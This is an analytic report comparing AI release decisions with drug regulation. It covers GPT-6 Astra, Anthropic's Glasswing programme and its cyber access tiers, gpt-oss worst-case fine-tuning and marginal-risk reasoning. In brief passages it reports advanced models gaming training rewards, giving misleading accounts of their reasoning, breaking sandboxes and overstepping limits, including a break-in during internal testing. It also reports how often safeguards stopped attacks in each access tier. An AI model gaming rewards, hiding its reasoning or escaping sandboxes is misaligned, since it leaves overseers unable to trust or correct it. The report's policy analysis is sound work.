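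The reader can't follow the last step, from the evidence to "sufficient", because the group relied on an internal Safeguards Report and the system card contains only a public summary of it. OpenAI says it left out details that might help attackers. That is a fair reason for withholding how the filters work, but it is less clear why it would prevent the company from stating how much risk it thought remained, or which result would have changed its mind. For example, the system card gives AISI's finding and its limitations, but not how much weight OpenAI's leadership gave the finding.

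Readers of EMA's reports also have to infer how benefits and risks were weighted, but they know that the benefits counted toward the decision. With Astra, a reader might reasonably conclude either that OpenAI expected large benefits and accepted some risk to get them, or that it thought the risk was negligible whatever the benefits. These positions would lead to different decisions on the next model, particularly if it were more useful and harder to control.

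We can infer part of OpenAI's reasoning from what it did. It delayed Astra, so it was willing to give up some benefit for lower risk. It released Astra with the strongest functions blocked, which suggests it thought general use was worth the remaining danger but public access to exploit writing was not worth the risk. It then rejected a later model for overstepping its limits. But commercial pressure could explain some of these choices as well as a judgment about public benefit could, and the published record isn't enough to separate the two.

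### Staff doubts about stronger models

A week after the GPT-6.2 release, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers would find a way to control such models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

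The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward in ways the developers did not intend. Second, the most advanced models show less of their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it. The second reason is consistent with what OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra in September, so it doesn't depend on anonymous sources alone.

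The article does not report how many employees share these doubts, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

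That last remark is a problem for any effects table about a release. In a drug trial, patients who don't get the drug are not exposed to its side effects, but a model that a company holds back can still do damage, because the company's own staff may go on using it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, before any release decision. Mills reports a proposal to reserve future top models for use inside the companies that built them. Comparing that option with a public release would require a third column in the table, and its entry for attacks outside the assigned task would not be zero.

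## Claude Mythos Preview: whose benefits and whose risks

A developer that has built a dangerous model has options between selling it to everyone and keeping it for its own staff. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and announced that it did not plan a general release. This is a form of staged access, in which a small vetted group gets a model first and others may follow. It resembles drug approval more than an ordinary launch does, because the users are identified and the product has a stated purpose.

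### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

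In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Attackers with such a model could do great damage. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent this. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The programme was therefore meant to give defenders a head start, which would lose value every month.

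In late April, Anthropic planned to give about 70 more companies access, for a total of roughly 120, but the White House told Anthropic it disagreed, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were concerned about security and computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The two sides had only recently begun to repair relations after Anthropic refused to let the military use its software without conditions, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). That dispute makes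 it harder to tell how much of the objection was about the model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, roughly twice as many as the White House had opposed adding, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners and the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the new members came from more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

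When FDA refuses a drug, it tells the company what evidence is missing. The public learned of the White House's objection from press reports, one of which relied on an anonymous official. Readers can't tell from these reports which organisations worried the officials or what Anthropic would have had to show to satisfy them.

### Access as an indication

Glasswing had a rough equivalent of a drug's indication. The condition was unrepaired flaws in software that many people depend on, and the "patients" were the organisations that maintain it. Anthropic chose its June group because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

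The match became closer in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals access with fewer automatic blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the versions for ordinary customers block most cybersecurity work because attackers can use the same skills as defenders. The conditions below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

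| Tier | Who may qualify | Permitted work | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting systems they own or maintain; some individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | No penetration testing, meaning trial break-ins |
| Red Team Access | Security testing firms, and in-house or government teams that attack systems to test them | The same, plus authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Only systems they have permission to test; blocks on ransomware and on tests of high-risk safety systems |
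| Specialized Access | A limited group that Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems, telecom networks and payments between banks | Fewest blocks |

Anthropic tested these access levels with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, which made five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage attacks. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and 34 succeeded. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the success rate without safeguards as 67.6%, almost the same as the 68% with Red Team Access.

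These results show that the tiers change what the model will do for a user, but not that the people in each tier are who they claim to be. That is also the weak point of OpenAI's restricted cyber access to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic does have more control than FDA in one respect. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that isn't on the label, whereas Anthropic can block a forbidden use while it is happening and keep records of what its customers do.

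In August Anthropic added a more restrictive form of access, in which users get the model's results but cannot give it instructions. Its Claude Security product scans a company's code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. This form of access is similar to a nurse giving a patient an infusion in hospital, so that the patient never takes the drug home. Natalizumab returned to the US market under controls of this kind.

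Once the users and the purpose are known, an assessor can fill in the two rows of FDA's grid that Anthropic's Risk Reports leave nearly empty, the condition and the current treatments. The condition is the number of serious flaws in important software and how long they remain. The current treatments are human testers, older automatic tools and earlier models. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions contained different code, and Mozilla may have worked harder on the later one, but few AI products have a benefit figure that comes as close to a comparison with existing treatment.

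### What they found and what got repaired

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. ETV Bharat notes that the partners' total comes from a survey that drew 33 reports from only some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true number is higher. It probably is, although partners with little to report may have been less likely to answer.

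Finding a flaw does not help anyone until somebody repairs it. The public can follow that step best in open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of its own scans. These were the counts on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
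| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside review, so the reported flaws are not a subset of the reviewed ones. About one reported flaw in eight had a patch. That number will rise, since many of the reports were only weeks old, and it may miss some patches because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But a patch benefits only the people who install it.

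Drug assessors also ask who decided that an outcome had occurred. In EMA's table for vandetanib, reviewers who did not know which patients had taken the drug judged whether a cancer had progressed. For software flaws, Claude makes the first judgment of severity. Reviewers agreed with Mythos Preview's rating for 62% of 1,752 open-source flaws that it had rated high or critical. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3%. Maintainers may play down faults in their own software, but they also know which parts of it an attacker could reach.

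In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, published a harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It reports that Anthropic's headline count had grown by nearly 12,000 findings since September, while its public ledger of individual flaws showed only 15 more fixes. The figure of 15 is misleading, because Anthropic's dashboard count of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. The ledger seems to record repairs late or incompletely, and Garrity himself had pointed out that it didn't match the dashboard. His criticism of the record-keeping is better supported than his conclusion that repairs had stalled.

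He also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he could trace to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. But the low figure is equally consistent with defenders repairing flaws before attackers find them. Telling the two explanations apart would require a similar set of flaws that nobody had reported, and no such comparison group exists.

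Some of the benefit would have arrived without the model. Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, and in September he had found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. This is the comparator problem again, since the programme deserves credit only for repairs that would otherwise have come later or not at all. But if other people keep finding the same flaws, attackers can find them too, which makes early repair more valuable.

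In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objects that outsiders cannot settle such questions. He rejects the claim that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and complains that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because describing an unrepaired flaw publicly would help attackers exploit it. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, so anyone can check later that the details were not altered, but the fingerprint does not show how serious the flaw was. FDA can check a company's files while keeping them confidential because its own reviewers see them, whereas Anthropic itself engaged the outside firms that checked individual flaws for Glasswing.

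When Anthropic launched a further programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software in October, it wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). It gave no measure of the risk, so readers cannot tell how much more it needs to fall.

### The cost to maintainers

The programme's side effects have fallen mostly on the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In May, some were so short of time that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves. Of 34 reports on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity, with nine awaiting a decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026)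 quotes Garrity's view that the burden is shifting to the people Glasswing promised to help.

False alarms take up maintainers' time and delay real repairs. Maintainers will also have less time to make those repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will give them 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it makes the flaw public. Anthropic says AI has made it much more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. In May it said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of the 530 it had reported had been patched by then. The average presumably leaves out the unpatched flaws, so 30 days may be less generous than it suggests.

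People who use the software but are not in the programme could also be worse off for a while. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP warned in a joint report that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm defenders in the near term, according to CyberScoop. If Anthropic publishes a flaw that has no patch, everyone who runs the software is exposed. Even a patch can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what changed and then target people who have not updated.

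### When everyone is a user

Glasswing's benefits are hard to measure, but an assessor at least knows where to look for them, which is not true of a general release. Anthropic's November models show the difference because they are one model sold in two forms. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and blocks risky cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, while Claude Mythos 5.2 lifts some of those limits for approved organisations. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. The rediscovery rate is a surrogate measure, but it relates directly to what the users want.

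Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor. That figure combines a benefit to the public with a possible benefit to attackers, since some of the newly allowed requests may not be legitimate. Anthropic believes the safeguards are as robust as before, but the benefits are still hard to total, because an allowed request might be a student's homework or a hospital's software repair, and no single unit measures the value of both. Anthropic also credits Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics. If that holds up, it is a real benefit, but an assessor could not express it as a rate per thousand users.

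The best evidence on general use concerns programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. The benefit looks enormous when measured by the amount of code, but might look close to zero when measured by what people chose to download. Code is a surrogate endpoint here, as tumour shrinkage is for survival. Glasswing's dashboard shows a similar drop, from tens of thousands of candidates to a few hundred patches, because people still have to check and finish the work.

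Company profits are a less direct measure of AI's benefits. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit. Companies reported these figures themselves, and managers cannot easily know what profit would have been without AI. Profits can also stay the same while customers gain, if every company in an industry cuts its costs and competition forces prices down. Conversely, a company can profit from AI by taking customers from a rival, which adds little to the public's welfare.

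The two results show how much the apparent benefit of general release depends on the endpoint, not that the benefit is small. Drug regulators deal with this by agreeing on the main endpoint with the company before the trial starts, but no AI developer has to name in advance the result that would count as a benefit.

Anthropic could have learned more from staged access. It admitted about 50 organisations in April and 150 in June. If it had chosen at random among equally suitable applicants, the later group would have served as a control for the earlier one, and researchers could have compared how many serious flaws each group still had open after two months. (Successful attacks would be a better endpoint, but they are too rare and too often hidden.) Anthropic instead chose the most important organisations first, which made sense for safety but means that any difference between the groups could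 reflect who was in them. Where access has to be limited anyway, a lottery among those next in line would have little downside.

### Harm to people who never took the drug

Drug regulators usually weigh benefits and harms to the same patient, but opioid painkillers forced them to consider harm to other people too. Patients take these drugs for pain, but the pills also reach relatives, friends and buyers, some of whom become addicted or die. In draft guidance from 2019, FDA told companies that it weighs misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among both patients and other people.

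FDA had already acted on this reasoning with Opana ER, a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone. The manufacturer, Endo, had reformulated the pill to make it harder to crush and misuse. Many of the people who misused it then switched from snorting the drug to injecting it, and shared needles contributed to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C in Indiana. In March 2017 a panel of outside experts voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. In June FDA asked Endo to take the drug off the market, and it did. The pill still relieved pain, but the harm that led to its removal fell largely on people outside the approved use.

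For an AI model, this approach would count harm to everyone, including people who have never heard of the product. It would also judge a safeguard by how people respond to it. Opana ER's crush-resistant tablet led some people to a more dangerous habit, and a filter that blocks one kind of request may lead attackers to try a different wording or a competitor's model. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their filters against determined attackers before release, but the problem with Opana ER was found by watching how people used it after release.

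FDA could track overdoses because they appear in hospital records, poison centre reports and death certificates, and laboratory tests can often identify the drug. A hacked company can rarely tell whether a model helped the attacker, or which one. Developers hold the records of misuse on their own systems, so a benefit-risk table would depend on them for most of its evidence about third parties.

Antibiotics also harm people who never take them, but more slowly, because every course of treatment gives resistant bacteria an advantage and those bacteria spread. The harm from a single prescription is too small to measure, so a doctor weighing it against one patient's benefit would nearly always prescribe. Since 2003 the FDA has required antibiotic labels to advise doctors to use these drugs only for infections that are proven, or strongly suspected, to be bacterial. The World Health Organization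 goes further and puts some antibiotics in a "Reserve" group, for use when others have failed.

FDA went furthest in 2005, when it withdrew approval of enrofloxacin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to poultry, because its use encouraged resistant *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that people catch from chicken meat. FDA estimated that thousands of Americans a year caught such infections and then received a related antibiotic that might not work. The drug benefited farmers and its manufacturer, while people who ate chicken bore the risk. It stayed on sale during the proceedings, which took almost five years, long enough for AI developers to replace their models several times.

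The antibiotic cases suggest adding up small harms across products, because each can look negligible on its own. They are also a precedent for holding back a product that works. But reserving an antibiotic keeps it effective, possibly for decades, even if nobody uses it in the meantime. Reserving Mythos Preview through Glasswing gave defenders a lead that Anthropic expected to last a year at most, and the lead was useful only if they acted on it quickly.

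An effects table that followed these precedents would have separate rows for different groups of people. For Glasswing it might look like this:

| Who is affected | Benefit to count | Harm to count | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with access | Serious flaws repaired early | Staff time, false alarms | At least 129,000 verified flaws, from a survey of some partners |
| Open-source maintainers | Free reports and suggested repairs | Time spent checking reports, pressure from deadlines | 5,087 reports and 629 known patches; 19 of 34 curl reports rejected |
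| People who rely on the software | Fewer successful attacks | Exposure to published flaws that they have not patched | No figure |
| Victims of misuse | Stronger defences, if their software is covered | Attacks in which the model helped | No figure |

The rows are fullest for the organisations that chose to take part and emptiest for everyone else.

### Consent, distribution and who speaks for the public

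More figures would not settle whether it is fair to add up the benefits and risks to those groups in one table. A natalizumab patient can read the warning and refuse the drug. Maintainers have some say over Glasswing, because they can ask for fewer reports or ignore them, and Anthropic sends its unchecked findings in bulk to those who asked for them. The customers of a bank or a water company have no say, because they did not choose the software, the company that scans it or the model that does the scanning. FDA faces the same problem with the relatives of opioid patients. Nobody asks the relatives, but Congress gave FDA the power to decide on the public's behalf, and courts can review how it does so.

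A positive total can also hide losses to some groups. Suppose a programme prevented 1,000 attacks on large banks but led to 100 extra attacks on small hospitals that were slow to install patches. The table would show a net gain of 900, and the hospitals would be right to object. Weighting an attack on a hospital more heavily could reverse the result, but someone would have to choose the weight.

Under staged access, the choice of members determines who gets protection first. Most of the named launch partners were large American technology companies. That choice is defensible, since a repair to Windows or Linux reaches far more people than a repair to one hospital's records system. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It has since tried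 to narrow the gap with Claude Security and $35 million in usage credits for open-source work. Organisations that neither build important software nor pay for an enterprise plan still have to wait for others to release patches.

The US government comes closest to representing the public here, but its position is awkward. It objected to expansion in April, worked with Anthropic on a larger expansion by June, and now helps review applicants for Specialized Access. It is also a customer, and The Decoder lists the National Security Agency among the organisations with early access. An agency that gathers foreign intelligence might value an unrepaired flaw that US citizens would want fixed. Members outside the United States depend on decisions that Anthropic makes with the US government, and their own governments have no stated part in the review.

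FDA's panel on Opana ER met in public and voted, but FDA remained responsible for the decision. Researchers assessing natalizumab asked patients' representatives how bad each outcome was. Open-source maintainers could play a similar role for Glasswing because they are easy to find and know how much of a burden the reports are, but they could not speak for people whose bank or hospital might be attacked. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body drawn from the private and public sectors might eventually run such projects. Anthropic did not say how the body would choose its members or whether it could overrule the company that owned the model.

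## OpenAI's gpt-oss: choosing what to compare a model with

Anthropic could choose who used Claude Mythos Preview and could end their access. OpenAI gave up that control over gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b when it released them with open weights on 5 August 2025. Anyone could download the weights, modify them and run the models on their own computers. OpenAI therefore had to consider what an attacker might modify the models to do, as well as how they behaved at release. Part of its case for releasing them was that other companies' open models were already about as capable. That argument works only if existing open models are the right comparator.

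### How dangerous could an attacker make it?

OpenAI had trained both models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can undo such training once they have the weights. A refusal rate, one of the main measures for GPT-6 Astra, is therefore of little use for judging an open model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead built, but did not release, dangerous versions of the larger model. The researchers removed the model's refusals and trained one version further in biology and another in hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Drug companies sometimes do something similar when they give volunteers more than the normal dose to see whether it disturbs the heart's rhythm.

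OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions that these tests were meant to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

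To answer the threshold question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with human experts and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. To answer the question about other open models, they compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies. The table combines results from the two documents, which report most results in relative terms.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
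|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | 63% (strong individual), 80% (experts' most common answer) | Between the two | About equal | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | About equal to all three |
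| Professional-level hacking challenges | No figure | No figure | 3 points below | Not compared |
| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | No figure | No figure | Both 0% | Not compared |

For the first row, Wallace and colleagues put the altered gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, while the model card puts o3 ahead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives o3's lead as 1.2 points. The paper and the model card tested slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a gap of about a point is too small to matter.

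OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

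On the other question, OpenAI decided that the release would not significantly advance open models' abilities in biology, because at least one rival came close on most tests. The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training and a web browser but tested the rivals largely as released, so a determined attacker could probably get more out of the rivals than the tests did. But the researchers' training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple, so they may have underestimated gpt-oss too. All the scores are surrogates, like most of those for GPT-6 Astra.

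METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It published its reasons for rejecting the other three. Most AI releases are less open than this, though the company being reviewed still chose which recommendations to accept.

Timing also affected the result. When OpenAI began its comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main open rival, and the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with a browser on SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI added them and reported that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. gpt-oss itself had not become safer. If OpenAI had released it a few weeks earlier, it would have had to decide whether a lead of 3 to 5 points was a significant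 advance, without having said how large a lead would count as one.

Neither question concerned benefits. OpenAI reported some, including a score close to o3's on a test of health conversations, and suggested that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. But it did not weigh these benefits against the small added risk it acknowledged.

### One set of figures, four comparators

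Developers focus on marginal risk partly because they can't measure total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data on how likely a model is to cause one, but developers can test whether one model does better than another. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

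The choice of comparator can decide the outcome of an assessment. On the test of unwritten practical knowledge, gpt-oss scored at least 10 points above the strong individual expert, which looks alarming, but it added almost nothing compared with o3 or Kimi K2. OpenAI gave no score for people using only the internet, so the example below uses invented figures to cover all the comparators. Suppose 1,000 people without laboratory training attempt a difficult task that stands in for part of a dangerous project, and 110 succeed with the new model. The developer will accept at most 30 more successes per 1,000 than with the comparator.

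| Comparator | Successes without the new model | Extra successes with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no internet | 20 | 90 | Refuse |
| Internet alone | 50 | 60 | Refuse |
| Developer's previous model | 90 | 20 | Release |
| Best rival model | 105 | 5 | Release |

Every row has the same model and the same developer risk tolerance. If the aim is to predict what this one release will change, the best rival is the right comparator, provided that the same people can get it. That condition matters for o3 because OpenAI can monitor o3's users and close their accounts, so an open model with the same scores is more dangerous. The internet-only row shows what AI as a whole has added, which is closer to what the public would want to know.

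As with GPT-6.2 Astra, the benefits need the same comparator as the risks. If a rival model already gives attackers most of the help that gpt-oss would, it probably gives doctors and programmers most of the help too, so the release adds less benefit as well as less risk. The remaining difference may be mainly convenience. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single high-end chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. That would suit a clinic that wants to keep its patients' records on site, but also an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only test scores and that ease of use could also affect marginal risk.

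In 2024, the US government adopted a strict definition of marginal risk in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy. Under this definition, a risk of open weights was marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and additional to the risk from weights that were already public. But NTIA warned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to release one more.

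### How small increases add up

The main objection to comparing a model with its latest rival is that the rival keeps improving. In the invented example, suppose each new model leads to 20 more successes than the best model before it. Each increase is under the limit of 30, so developers approve every release. After five more releases, 210 people in 1,000 succeed, compared with 50 using the internet alone, without anyone having decided that 160 extra successes were acceptable.

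Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which one company weakens its safeguards and several others, whose policies allow them to match it, do the same at once.

Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could otherwise reach dangerous levels without any single release adding much risk. OpenAI's High threshold is supposed to limit absolute risk. But OpenAI defines High partly by whether a model significantly increases "existing risk vectors for severe harm". If "existing" risks come to include those from last year's open models, the limit will rise as open models become more dangerous.

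Drug trials can drift in a similar way, which statisticians call biocreep. When a good treatment already exists, it is often unethical to give patients a placebo, so companies run non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is no worse than the current one by more than an agreed margin. Suppose an antibiotic cures 80% of patients, placebo cures 50%, and the margin is 10 percentage points. A second drug that cures 70% might pass against the first, a third that cures 60% might pass against the second, and a fourth that cures 50% might pass against the third. Every trial would have succeeded, but the fourth drug is no better than placebo.

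A drug company tries to match or beat the existing treatment, so the drift happens only if several slightly worse drugs in a row happen to pass. AI developers try to make each model more capable than the last, and more capable models can usually do more harm, so the drift goes in the same direction every time, even without bad luck.

Regulators can prevent biocreep by basing the margin on how much the original drug improved on placebo, and by comparing new drugs with a well-established treatment instead of the most recent one. AI developers could similarly keep comparing their models with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with the internet alone, however good rival models become. However, a fixed baseline may lead a company to hold back a model whose release would change very little because similar models are already available.

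Another option is a limit on the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. Such a limit doesn't change when a competitor builds something worse. But applying it requires a reliable estimate of risk, which AI developers don't have, so Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk limits mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

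Some safety rules do compare a product with its competitors. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That rule holds risk steady or lowers it, because the comparator is the best available system. AI developers' policies can increase risk, since they allow a company to relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues say it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

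### What one refusal achieves

Developers reply that if only one company withholds its model, the risk may fall little or not at all. In the invented example, if the best rival model is already public, 105 people succeed even without the new model, so withholding it prevents only 5 successes. The company would lose customers and influence, and the public would lose whatever benefits the new model offered.

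OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards on these grounds only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI says it would acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy requires the company's board and trust to approve any Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role.

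The reply is right about the effect of a single refusal, but every developer can make the same argument. One company's refusal would prevent only 5 successes, but if all of them held back models of this kind, 50 people would succeed instead of 110, which is 60 fewer. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with only three to ten leading developers, one company's share of the risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total is unacceptable, a tenth of it may be as well. The post also objects that normalising marginal-risk reasoning makes cooperation harder.

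Companies may also be wrong about their competitors. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer often cannot see a rival's safeguards or test its model properly, and has an interest in concluding that those safeguards are weak. Even when the developer is right, weaker safeguards can add risk. Harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people who use the model, and an attacker may be able to combine two models that have different strengths.

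Some of these problems were smaller for gpt-oss, because its main comparators were open models that OpenAI could download and test directly. A marginal-risk argument is therefore better supported when the rival model is open. The best evidence would be two comparisons published together, one with the best rival and one with a fixed baseline, so that readers could see both how much risk a release adds and how much total risk has risen.

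### Weights cannot be recalled

Natalizumab left the market and returned under stricter controls, but a developer cannot do this with open weights. OpenAI acknowledged that once gpt-oss was out, it could not add safeguards to attackers' copies or revoke their access. A website can delete a model's files, but people who already have them can pass them on. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls distribution. If a developer finds and corrects a flaw in an open model, people who have built products on it may never install the new version.

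Two products with the same expected benefits and harms can therefore call for different decisions. Suppose a product does 10 units of good a month for two years, with a 10% chance that it also does 60 units of harm a month. On average, the good outweighs the harm by 4 units a month. Suppose also that full release would reveal the harm after three months, while a trial with vetted users would reveal it after six. The table shows the expected total over the two years, ignoring any benefit to the trial's users.

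| Type of product | Release now | Run the trial first, then release if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Can be recalled | 201 | 162 |
| Cannot be recalled | 96 | 162 |

It is better to release a product now and watch closely if the company can recall it, and to wait if it can't, even though the monthly balance is positive in both cases. This result depends on the trial revealing the harm and on users not losing too much in the meantime. It is a reason for staged access, with closed access first and the weights released later.

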